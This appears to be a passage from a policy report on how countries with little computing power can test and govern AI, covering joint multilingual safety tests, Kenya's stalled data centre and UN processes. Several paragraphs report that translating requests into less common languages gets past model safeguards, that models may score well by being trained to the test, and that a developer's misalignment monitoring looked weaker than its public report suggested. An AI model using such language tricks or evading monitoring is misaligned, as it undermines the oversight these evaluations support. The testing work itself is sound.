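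The well-documented decline in building doesn't have to mean a decline in testing. Academics who could no longer afford to train large models turned to studying ones that companies gave away. Google published its language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference. Running and adapting BERT took far less compute than Google needed to develop its models. But companies decided which of their models to publish, and so which ones outsiders could study.

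A testing institute that downloads a model's weights can already repeat a test exactly, keep its questions private so that no developer can train a model to pass them, and retrain a copy to see how easily someone could strip out the safeguards. Where local firms and ministries run open-weight models, as in Malaysia's national AI programme, faults in those models also matter most locally.

But in late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and the leading developers have still stronger models that they haven't released. Models' hacking ability improves a lot in a few months, and an institute that had only open weights could not have tested Mythos or the safeguards around Fable 5. The gap does give testers warning. If a closed model can do something dangerous, an institute can have a test for it ready by the time an open-weight model with the same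 ability is released.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have also shared the work of testing AI. Their testing bodies formed an international network in 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the network's first trial, which the United States, Britain and Singapore led that November. The trial used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute, the trial confirmed that testing in several languages was possible and that the institutes needed to agree on their methods.

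According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking, but the testers used only part of the prompt set in some languages.

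Human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, even in languages with plenty of training text, such as Mandarin and Japanese. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of the attempts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in at least one other language.

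The most useful result for a government choosing a model was in Kiswahili, where the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points, a gap that is hard to explain by chance. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which model was which, so a Kenyan ministry that read the published report would learn that one of two popular models was much less safe in Kiswahili, but not which one to avoid.

The exercise also tested how well a third model could grade answers. Its grades differed from those of human graders on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, it accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The tested model explained that the hair must have its root and be stored properly, then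 recommended a lawyer. The grading model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because it helped the user. A team that relied on the automatic grader alone would overestimate safety in such cases, and by different amounts in different languages.

Graders need to know local law and customs as well as the language. Canada was responsible for Cantonese, and its team judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether the models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. A team in another country might have had to mark the same answer differently. Cantonese speakers in Guangdong, Hong Kong or Malaysia had no government of their own in the exercise to raise such points.

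The results are only a first look. The institutes graded a single run in each language, most languages had few graders, and neither model was near the frontier by the time Vij and colleagues published in 2026. Still, the evidence has reached people who write safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, cites the joint test in explaining how attackers can get past safeguards with less common languages, mixed languages or unusual scripts. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

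Kenya was the only clear member of the Global South among the nine participants, since Singapore is in Asia but richer than most of Europe. Neither of the cloud censuses found any AI chips in Kenya, but it could still take part because Singapore ran the models for everyone. Only Australia and Japan also ran their own tests, in one language each. Canada, France and Britain have far more compute than Kenya, but they too mainly contributed translations, graders and advice. Gemma 2 has 27 billion parameters, so even at 16 bits each its weights take only 54 GB and fit on one H100.

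Kenya contributed evidence about AI models without hosting AI chips in a public cloud, which shows that a government does not need its own machines to do so. Kenya's influence over the design of the test is less clear, since Singapore chose the settings, wrote the grading guide and analysed the results. The prompts also came from existing datasets, two of them American-led and one Japanese. A government that sends graders can report what a model does in its language, but it has less say over which harms the test covers.

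### Southeast Asia's case

Ee and Kraprayoon argue that Southeast Asia has knowledge that other countries' testers lack. Their main example is organised online fraud. The United Nations estimates that hundreds of thousands of people work in the region's scam centres, many of them victims of trafficking, and Americans alone lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these groups in 2023. A test of whether AI makes such criminals more dangerous should start from how they operate in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, including what holds them back, which American engineers are poorly placed to know. A chatbot helps the criminals a lot if their main problem is finding staff who write good English, but much less if their main problem is moving the stolen money.

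A model's weaknesses in Thai matter outside Thailand too, because anyone can translate a forbidden request into Thai and try again. Ee and Kraprayoon write that this makes "a vulnerability in one language a vulnerability everywhere". It is therefore in developers' own interest to listen to Thai testers. Local engineers have already built Typhoon2-Safety, a filter for unsafe Thai text.

Participation within the region is very uneven. Singapore chaired a session at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, while Thailand and Vietnam did not attend. Singapore also co-led both joint tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a web page about the later test, mentions that a Singapore government agency and the group Humane Intelligence organised an Asia-Pacific contest in late 2024 to find models' failures in several languages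 and cultures. Malaysia did not take part in the joint test, although Malay was one of its ten languages. The test did not include Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Burmese or Khmer.

Kenya took part in the test and Malaysia didn't, although Malaysia has a large data-centre industry and Kenya has very little AI computing. This suggests that having a public body responsible for testing AI, and a place in the network, mattered more for joining this exercise than hosting data centres. One pair of countries isn't enough to show how much computing power matters in general.

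Ee and Kraprayoon write that to "truly engage" in cutting-edge research and technical standards, Southeast Asia must build up its local talent and infrastructure, including power, fast internet and advanced compute. For the near future, they recommend a cheaper approach in which AI companies and Western governments give the region's researchers compute credits, which are prepaid time on someone else's machines, and exchange doctoral students and senior staff with them. Credits would easily cover tests like those worked out above, but a company might not renew them for a team that had just embarrassed it.

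### Expertise and access or owned machines

The usual reply to calls for more compute is that testers mainly need skill and access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's arrangement with Anthropic, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

METR's work in October 2026 shows how much access can matter. Anthropic had reported a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what their makers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit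 to the company's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A government that had only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, however many accelerators it owned. METR corrected that view by reading a document. This is the best evidence for the reply, though the review was fairly light. The three reviewers relied on Anthropic's own account of its models, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

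A longer METR study that autumn examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about half a working year for one person. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data, using free tokens from the company mostly to analyse that data. Velland could easily pay for a team of that size, but it would have difficulty finding people with the right experience and getting Anthropic to give them access.

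Readers of that study have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on private information, judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July. A minister in Nairobi or Jakarta who wanted to challenge or use that judgement in a negotiation could not check the evidence behind it.

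Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. On this view, even a small public test is useful to a negotiator if other countries can repeat it. But it can't replace access to unreleased models, so countries outside the United States need both their own tests and some way to see the private evidence.

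Few of them are close to getting that access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. The outside evaluators that Anthropic named in October are METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, all headquartered in the United States or Europe. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluation, or at least $400 million a year combined. Fully inspecting a frontier developer is therefore becoming expensive, even though a language test is cheap.

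There is still a good argument for buying machines, because they could help a country keep skilled people. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that running a large cluster is a specialised skill that universities seldom have, so engineers tend to learn it where the clusters are. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad. If Velland's best testers leave for a company that offers them better machines, a few servers at home, or a share of a public cluster, might be worth the money even if every test could run on rented machines. Testers could also use the servers to retrain open models and invent new tests, which takes more compute than running existing ones. This argument supports buying a modest amount of compute for testers, but not a frontier data centre, and it doesn't apply to a country that has no testers yet.

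Developers still grant access mostly as a favour. According to Bot Mutiny, METR told its readers that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. A small country's institute would have even less to bargain with. But the terms of access are not fixed. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Governments that want a say in those standards could ask for evaluation teams to include speakers of their languages, and for a rule that evaluators may always disclose when a developer has removed the evidence behind a conclusion.

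## Electricity, connectivity and public digital systems

Testers can find out whether a model gives dangerous answers in Kiswahili, but regulators also need to know what AI systems do once hospitals, banks and ministries use them. Finding this out requires electricity, networks, usable records and a way to hear from the people affected, though most of the work doesn't require accelerators. The implementation argument is that a state without these basics cannot apply AI rules, and so has little experience to offer other negotiators.

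### What a regulator needs besides compute

Suppose a chain of rural clinics in Marenia uses a foreign AI system to decide which patients should see a doctor. The system sends some children with malaria home because it misreads the words their parents use for fever. To stop this, the Marenian regulator relies on several kinds of infrastructure.

When a clinic loses electricity, incident reporting is the first task to fail. A nurse who notices a problem with an AI system can't send a report, and the clinic's computers stop recording the system's advice. She could post a paper form, but it might arrive weeks later, and an inspector could not reconstruct the unrecorded advice.

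Fibre-optic cables carry data within a country, and submarine cables carry nearly all of it between continents. Marenia's officials need these cables to join negotiations by video, and its inspectors need them to read the AI company's logs if the company stores them abroad. One accident can break several cables at once. In March 2024, breaks in four cables off West Africa disrupted the internet in Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and several of their neighbours. A ministry can keep a satellite link as a backup, though it is usually slower.

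Inspectors also need data in a usable form. Twenty clinics might each report one child wrongly sent home. These mistakes would look unrelated to a regulator reading each clinic's own paper files, but if the clinics all record diagnoses and languages in the same codes, a computer can quickly show that the twenty families speak the same language.

Digital public infrastructure makes AI rules easier to enforce. It consists of the shared public systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which other services are built. A reliable business register shows who runs an AI system and who is legally responsible for it. Personal identity records let a regulator check that fifty complaints come from fifty different people. A data exchange lets a health ministry send only the relevant records instead of its whole database, and a payment system can deliver compensation to affected families.

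These systems also create problems for the regulator. A nurse who must log in with her national identity number to report her employer may keep quiet, and a government could use the same login to track its critics. Marenia would probably want to accept anonymous reports as well, even though they are harder to check. If the law gives inspectors no right to see the logs, an identity system cannot make up for that.

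Poor security puts all of this at risk. In July 2023 a cyberattack disrupted eCitizen, the portal through which Kenyans use government services. A leak from an AI regulator could expose patients and whistleblowers, and it would give developers a good reason to refuse to share confidential information. Anthropic kept evidence out of METR's public study and would be unlikely to send it to a ministry whose email is easy to break into. Njaaga's *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data* describes a Kenyan service meant to keep sensitive government and business data in the country. Storing data there helps protect it from foreign legal claims, but doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an official's password.

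### How many people a regulator can reach online

Public consultation depends most on internet access. Many papers still repeat 2024 figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. On 3 November 2026, ITU (2026) published new estimates that 76% of the world's population uses the internet. The announcement did not include a figure for Africa, but the previous edition, *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (ITU, 2025), put internet use there at 36%. The 2024 figures below come from Tech Brew (2024).

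| ITU edition | High-income countries | Low-income countries | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 93% | 27% | 38% |
| 2025 | 94% | 23% | 36% |
| 2026 | 93% | 32% | not in the announcement |

The table should not be read as a trend, because ITU recalculates earlier years when better data arrives and the list of low-income countries also changes. The older numbers are still being cited. For example, a World Bank blog post on the *Atlas of Global Development 2026* puts internet use in low-income countries at less than a quarter of the population.

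On the newest estimate, about two-thirds of people in low-income countries are offline, and a ministry that consults the public only through a website will not hear from them. The people it does hear from are not a fair sample either. The Guardian Nigeria's *Only 36% of Africa connected despite six billion global online population* covers the 2025 edition, in which 31% of African women and 40% of African men were online. In a country with those rates and equal numbers of men and women, women would make up

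31 ÷ (31 + 40) ≈ 44%

of the people online. The rural gap is wider. According to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025), 14% of rural residents in low-income countries use the internet, about a third of the urban rate. If two-thirds of a country's people lived in the countryside, these rates would make them only 40% of its internet users. The rural figure predates ITU's latest revision, so the true rate may now be higher.

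More masts alone would do little to increase mobile broadband use in Africa. allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026), which covers an index by GSMA, the mobile operators' industry body, reports that mobile broadband covers 92% of Africans but only 28% use it on a device of their own. GSMA mainly blames the cost of devices, limited digital skills and a lack of relevant local content. The price of data also matters. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income, while the usual target is 2%.

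Slow or expensive connections also limit who can follow a negotiation from home. The average mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country carries 3.4 gigabytes a month. A video call uses very roughly one gigabyte an hour, so six hours of a UN session would take almost two months' worth of data. Officials in the capital usually have an office connection, but a village health group or an independent researcher may not.

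Regulators have cheaper ways to reach people. ITU estimates that 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, far more than use the internet. Marenia could take reports by text message or telephone and announce a consultation on the radio. A determined ministry can still consult the public, although low internet use makes this slower and more expensive.

### Kenya's gigawatt data centre

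Reporting incidents takes very little electricity compared with running a frontier data centre. Kenya learned how much electricity such a centre can need from a project announced during President William Ruto's visit to Washington in May 2024. Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42 planned to build a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 kilometres from Nairobi, and to open Microsoft's first East African cloud region there.

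According to Tom's Hardware, the first phase was to have a capacity of 100 megawatts (MW) and the long-term goal was 1,000 MW. Tech-ish (2026) gives Kenya's grid capacity as 3,192 MW. The first phase would therefore have needed

100 ÷ 3,192 ≈ 3%

of the country's capacity, and the full site

1,000 ÷ 3,192 ≈ 31%.

TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Slows Microsoft-G42 Data Centre Push Over Power Constraints* (2026) reported in May that the government had suspended plans for the data centre because the grid could not support it at the intended scale. According to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026), Ruto had told local leaders that the site would need a third of national capacity. He said that to switch it on, "we would need to shut off power for half the country". He wants Kenya to have 10,000 MW by 2030, about three times its current capacity.

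Figures in Tom's Hardware suggest that Ruto was exaggerating, although the article says he was not. With the full site running, the grid would have 2,192 MW left for everyone else, which is 252 MW less than Kenya's record peak demand of 2,444 MW. Kenya would therefore have to disconnect about a tenth of its other demand at the busiest hour. The real shortfall would be larger, because some power stations are always under repair and dams run low in a drought. Ruto was still right that Kenya can't spare 1,000 MW. But the first phase would have raised peak demand to only 2,544 MW, which leaves more than 600 MW unused on paper.

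Neither Microsoft nor G42 has publicly explained the delay. G42 declined to comment to Semafor, and Microsoft did not immediately respond. Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *Microsoft’s $1bn Kenya Data Centre Project Delayed Over Power Demands*, reports that the talks stalled because Kenya could not guarantee payments at the level the companies wanted. Such a guarantee would presumably have committed the government to pay for computing capacity whether or not anyone used it. Unnamed Kenyan officials told Semafor that the Treasury had not approved the technology ministry's request for funding. By August 2025 both sides knew that the site would not open on time.

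Money therefore explains the timing better than electricity does. The project was in trouble months before Ruto's speech, and a shortage of power for the full site doesn't explain why nobody had started on the first phase, although the companies may have been unwilling to build 100 MW without some assurance of the rest. Ruto also had a reason to stress electricity, since he was using the example to defend a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other large projects. In September 2026, Microsoft chose a specialist in government relations to lead its East African business. Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, called the data centre the company's "most stalled African project".

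Kenya's grid is also unreliable. Khusoko reports that customers average 3.865 interruptions a month, against the regulator's target of 2.15. Khusoko counts this against the data centre, but a site beside a geothermal plant could have its own power line and backup generators. The interruptions are more worrying for clinics and county offices, which would have to rely on ordinary grid connections to report AI incidents.

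The suspension deprived Kenya of a possible source of legal authority over a large computing site, although an American company would have run the cloud services there. Kenya could still contribute evidence, since Kenyan graders had already helped test models that Singapore ran. If Kenya wanted its own machines for such tests, one rack of 72 GPUs would be more than enough and would draw about a ten-thousandth of the full Olkaria site's power.

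### Obstacles to using AI and obstacles to governing it

Surveys of AI adoption give only a rough guide to what a regulator lacks, because the price of a smartphone can stop a farmer from using a chatbot without stopping an official from inspecting one. Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) reports that only 5% of African businesses say they have the affordable AI they need. Subsidies might greatly help the businesses that lack it, but the government could still have no idea how their systems treat customers.

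AI can also affect people who don't use it. The parents at the Marenian clinics may never have owned a phone, and a bank can use AI to refuse a loan to someone who is offline. Postponing oversight until most of the population uses AI would be unwise, because the people least able to complain online may already depend on its decisions.

Power cuts and skills shortages hinder both the use and governance of AI, although inspectors and customers need different skills. Other obstacles mainly affect governance, such as a law that gives no right to inspect, a regulator with no budget, or a purchase contract that lets the supplier keep its logs secret. A country could remove these with few new machines if its politicians wanted to.

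The common indexes measure the first kind of obstacle much better than the second. Africa averages 59 out of 100 on ITU's development index and Europe averages 93, according to CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain*. The index draws on figures for internet use, coverage, data traffic and prices. ITU (2026) calls it "only a partial assessment" of meaningful connectivity, and it does not measure whether anyone can regulate AI.

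GSMA's index includes policy. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reports that ten of Africa's 54 countries now combine strong digital development with good digital policy, up from three in 2024 (Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa). Yet South Africa later had to withdraw its draft AI policy because it contained invented references. Good general policy for telecoms and digital services evidently doesn't guarantee competent work on AI.

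Still, some adoption probably makes regulators better, as long as somebody records what goes wrong. Where few organisations use AI, a regulator receives few reports and learns slowly, and officials who have never worked with a model may not know what to ask its developer.

### What to build first

Governments with little money disagree about what to build first. Ruto says it has to be electricity. Semafor's correspondent similarly argues that Kenya and many other African countries can't take full advantage of the AI boom because they lack basic infrastructure. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so a country that waits to start will fall further behind. This infrastructure is also useful whatever happens to AI, since the same power can supply clinics, schools and factories.

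Governments could instead build identity, payment and oversight systems now and rent computing power in the meantime. Kenya will soon have more computing power to rent. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* (2026) reports that Oracle, an American cloud company, is close to opening a cloud region in a Nairobi data centre. Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, is building a 44 MW site nearby, which would need about 1.4% of national electricity capacity. Governments can also pool their demand for rented machines, as India has done with its shared compute.

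Starting with oversight also helps a government bargain. Its leverage is greatest before it signs a contract, but if it has no regulator by then, its negotiators won't know which logs or inspection rights to ask for. Microsoft and G42 wanted a large financial commitment from Kenya, which could have asked for such rights in return.

Renting computing power has serious weaknesses, however. A broken cable can cut off access to machines abroad, and a US government order can apply even to a cloud region in Nairobi if an American company runs it. A sensible regulator would keep its incident reports and case files on modest local servers, with copies elsewhere, and rent only for heavy work such as testing models. If the rented machines went offline, the regulator would lose some tests but could still receive complaints and issue orders.

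Some proposals try to avoid the choice. After the Olkaria project stalled, allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) reported that experts favoured smaller sites, which place less strain on a grid. *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026) describes Amaco Energy Group's plan for a site that would take no power from the national grid. That would protect other customers from shortages, but it would not make a rural clinic's supply more reliable. A large customer on the public grid, by contrast, might help pay for power stations and lines that other people could use.

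The right order of investment depends on a country's goal. If it wants to host frontier training, power has to come first, because good administration cannot make up for a grid that lacks the capacity to supply a 1,000 MW site. If it mainly wants to apply AI rules and speak about them from experience, it can start with a telephone line for reports, common codes for records and a few inspectors with legal powers. Clinics that lose power every day would need solar panels and batteries as part of the same project, but these cost far less than tripling national generating capacity.

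It is less certain that other governments would listen. A regulator with two years of comparable incident reports could show that a proposed reporting deadline is unrealistic for rural clinics, or that one model fails far more often in a particular language. Developers and larger states could ignore those findings, most easily if only one small country had collected the reports.

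## Influence without much computing power

Whether larger states listen to a small country's test results or incident reports depends partly on what else the country can offer or withhold. Some governments with far less computing power than the United States or China have changed AI rules or the behaviour of AI companies, while others that host large data centres have changed very little.

### Governments that shaped rules without leading in compute

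The European Union has little of the world's AI computing power, but it can enforce rules on American developers because they want to sell to its 450 million people. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that all countries other than the United States and China together had about a tenth of that computing power. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for makers of general-purpose models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for such models, which commits them to report to the EU's AI Office on the risks of their most capable systems. The Act also applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code.

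The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed AI governance in 135 countries and territories. The EU's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections added since the index's first edition, presumably because it applies in all 27 member states. Governments elsewhere that want access to the European market, or European development money, tend to write similar rules into their own law, according to *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. This is often called the Brussels Effect. Okolo and Raji cite critics who worry that the copied rules fit badly where regulators are weaker.

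The EU's large market gives it power over what companies sell there, but it can't force them to sell, as ENISA's loss of Mythos showed. The EU also has some computing power of its own, so its example shows only that a government can have influence without owning a large share.

Singapore contributes evidence and shapes texts, mainly through its expertise and its willingness to organise other people's work. The 2024 guide to AI governance from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has the same four main parts as Singapore's older framework: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management and communication with those affected. But Singapore has plenty of data centres and ran the models in the joint tests, so it isn't an example of a country without computing power. Its standing in AI testing also didn't keep it off the American list of five countries with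 a high risk of chip diversion.

States that control a step in chip production can refuse to supply others. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV lithography machine to China, and ASML has not delivered one there since. The Netherlands did not need to own AI computers to have this effect. However, it acted under American pressure, and the decision restricts who can make chips, not how developers test their models.

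Taiwan shows that the power to cut off the supply of chips may help little in a negotiation. Its factories make most of the world's AI chips, and it could halt most frontier development by closing them, though this would be ruinous for Taiwan itself. Yet Taiwan is not a UN member, so it cannot send a national delegation to the UN's talks on AI.

Neither cloud census found any AI chips in Zambia, but Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact of 2024. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a set of slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, quotes the compact, in which governments committed to setting up a scientific panel "with balanced geographic representation" and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on how both would work, and the General Assembly adopted the terms in August 2025.

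Those terms allow at most two of the panel's 40 members to have the same nationality. The United States and China have roughly nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power, but their nationals can make up at most four members, or a tenth of the panel.

These small states shaped a text because each UN member has one vote and because larger states trusted them to run a fair negotiation. The diplomats who lead such talks choose which compromise goes into the next draft, but they would soon lose that trust if they used the role to push their own country's demands. Their influence is also limited because the texts they steered set up bodies that can only advise and discuss.

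### Hosts that shape few rules

Malaysia has one of the largest data-centre industries in Southeast Asia, much of it serving foreign companies. It attends UN meetings and contributes to ASEAN's texts, but so does Laos, and neither role depends on having data centres. In November 2026, the United States exerted influence over Malaysia's industry through a rule that changed which customers its data centres may serve.

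Ireland and Denmark make a better comparison because they are similar in wealth and population. American companies run a large cluster of data centres in Ireland, while the 2023 census found no AI chips in any Danish cloud region. Both countries voted on the AI Act, and the EU's voting rules are based on the number of states and their populations, so Ireland's data centres gave its vote no extra weight. Ireland does have unusual influence over how American technology companies use personal data, but that is because many of them have their European headquarters in Dublin, not because of the data centres.

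Cai and Guan suggest that foreign cloud companies may shape a host country's AI development more directly than any agreement between governments does. A ministry that builds its services on one company's platform tends to adopt that company's data formats and models too, and finds it hard to leave. Their examples include Microsoft's expansion in Kenya, although the company's planned cloud region there has stalled.

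These cases show that hosting foreign-run machines does not by itself give a country much say. Hosting could still be useful, since a country could make audits or inspection rights a condition of its permits, but few hosts seem to have tried this.

### What large numbers of states have won

Countries with few computers have many votes, and in 2026 they had several places to use them.

| | Who takes part | What it offers on compute | Does it bind anyone? |
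|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration, February | Over 80 countries | Makes wider access an objective | No |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | Delegations from 163 countries | Co-chairs list compute among the gaps that decide who can govern AI | No; the co-chairs wrote a summary, not an agreement |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Evidence about unequal capacity | No; it only advises |
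| World AI Cooperation Organisation, Shanghai, July | 29 founding countries | China offers members and others infrastructure and training | It makes no AI rules |

The New Delhi summit was the first in its series to take place in the Global South. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a brief from a think tank of developing countries, credits it with showing how those countries' concerns can be at the centre of the agenda. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments had mostly discussed the dangers of frontier models rather than access to compute. India and the countries that supported it got access to compute onto the agenda, but the summit's declaration is voluntary and sets no amount, price or deadline for anyone's access.

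A weak international text can still lead to funding. The UN's advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in 2024, and the Global Digital Compact then asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". Schoemaker now reports a proposed $3 billion fund, along with a capacity-building network for which governments have nominated centres in more than 20 countries. The fund would cover less than a tenth of the cost of the $32 billion data centre in Abilene, so it can't give the Global South frontier compute. It could pay for a great deal of testing, and for training officials, if governments and companies choose to contribute.

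Schoemaker points out that smaller groups such as the G7 decide their own membership, and that the states with the least leverage are the UN's strongest defenders. Uruguay's representative, speaking in July for the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, warned that the next divide "will increasingly be about access to the capacity to shape technology". But some governments can't use the seats they already have, and Schoemaker mentions delegations that lack the expertise to follow a technical process and governments that can't afford to send anyone. These governments would probably gain more influence from a travel budget and two good analysts than from a data centre.

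Observers disagree about the new organisation in Shanghai. SAIIA thinks it positions Beijing as a rule-maker, while Schoemaker calls it a cooperation body, "not a rule-making one". Its founders include Russia, Brazil and South Africa, and the United States stayed away. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) describes Beijing courting developing countries at the conference in Shanghai with training, infrastructure and a bid for more influence over global rules. Both descriptions of the organisation could turn out to be right, because members that come to rely on Chinese machines and training may adopt Chinese technical standards without anyone passing a rule. The organisation is only a few months old, so it is too early to say whether its smaller members can change what Beijing proposes.

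Some civil society groups want much more than any of these bodies offers. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two coalitions of campaign groups argue that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy" because it lets powerful companies escape responsibility while poorer countries supply minerals, land, water and badly paid labour. They complain that the many summits have failed to deal with this and ask the Geneva Dialogue to commit to investing in "global public compute". The summary of their demands leaves open who would run the machines, which would very likely need American chips.

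In a Geneva speech that APC (2026) published, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications said he felt "a bit uneasy" about designing new arrangements for AI while governments were still working on digital governance in general. He wanted governments to learn from older processes such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum, where campaigners and engineers already take part. That seems sensible for small delegations, since every additional forum means more meetings for them to attend.

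### Counting who is left out

People often cite two statistics as proof that most countries have no part in AI governance. The better-known one comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN advisory body's 2024 final report, which found that seven countries were parties to all of seven prominent AI initiatives and 118 were parties to none.

The seven initiatives were the OECD AI principles (2019), the G20 AI principles (2019), the Global Partnership on AI's 2022 ministerial declaration, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Bletchley summit declaration, the Seoul summit declaration, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention. The advisory body's slides break the 118 countries down by UN regional group.

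| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The regional gap is real and very large, but the finding that only seven countries had joined all seven initiatives follows from the choice of initiatives. One was a G7 process, so no more than seven countries could have joined them all. Two other countries had joined six, and they would presumably also have joined every initiative on the list if the G7 process had been left out.

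The count also leaves out regional agreements, and it doesn't treat a country as a participant just because it belongs to the EU or the African Union. Most importantly, it excludes UN texts. Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* notes that 193 states adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. If the advisory body had included that recommendation, the number of countries outside every initiative would have been almost zero. Leaving it out is reasonable for a study of membership in smaller initiatives, but less so for a claim about AI governance as a whole.

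Later versions of the count are often less precise. ASEAN wrote in 2024 that "only seven" of the UN's 193 members are part of major AI governance initiatives, when 75 had joined at least one. Joining meant signing a text or, in the Council of Europe's case, taking part in the drafting. The count therefore doesn't distinguish countries that changed a text from those that only signed it.

The slides contain one more figure that bears on the question of compute. Nine of the 118 outsiders were among the top 60 AI nations. Assuming that all 60 are UN members, 51 of them had joined something:

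51 ÷ 60 = 85%

of the leading AI nations, compared with

(75 − 51) ÷ (193 − 60) ≈ 18%

of the rest. Strength in AI was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for joining, but it went with a much better chance. This is what one would expect if AI capacity, compute included, enables participation, though the leading AI nations are also mostly rich and well connected, which may explain much of the gap.

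The second statistic is less reliable. SAIIA writes that fewer than one in ten AI governance frameworks come from the Global South, which leaves "Africa, Asia and Latin America as rule-takers". This probably comes from a review by two think tanks, Brazil's Igarapé Institute and the American organization New America. In a brief for the G20's think-tank network, T20 Brasil reports that the review found over 470 sets of AI principles from 2011 to 2023, with 5% from Latin America and the Caribbean and 2% from Africa. Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* correctly adds these up to 7% from Latin America and Africa. The figures exclude India, Indonesia and the rest of developing Asia, so they can't support a claim about the whole Global South.

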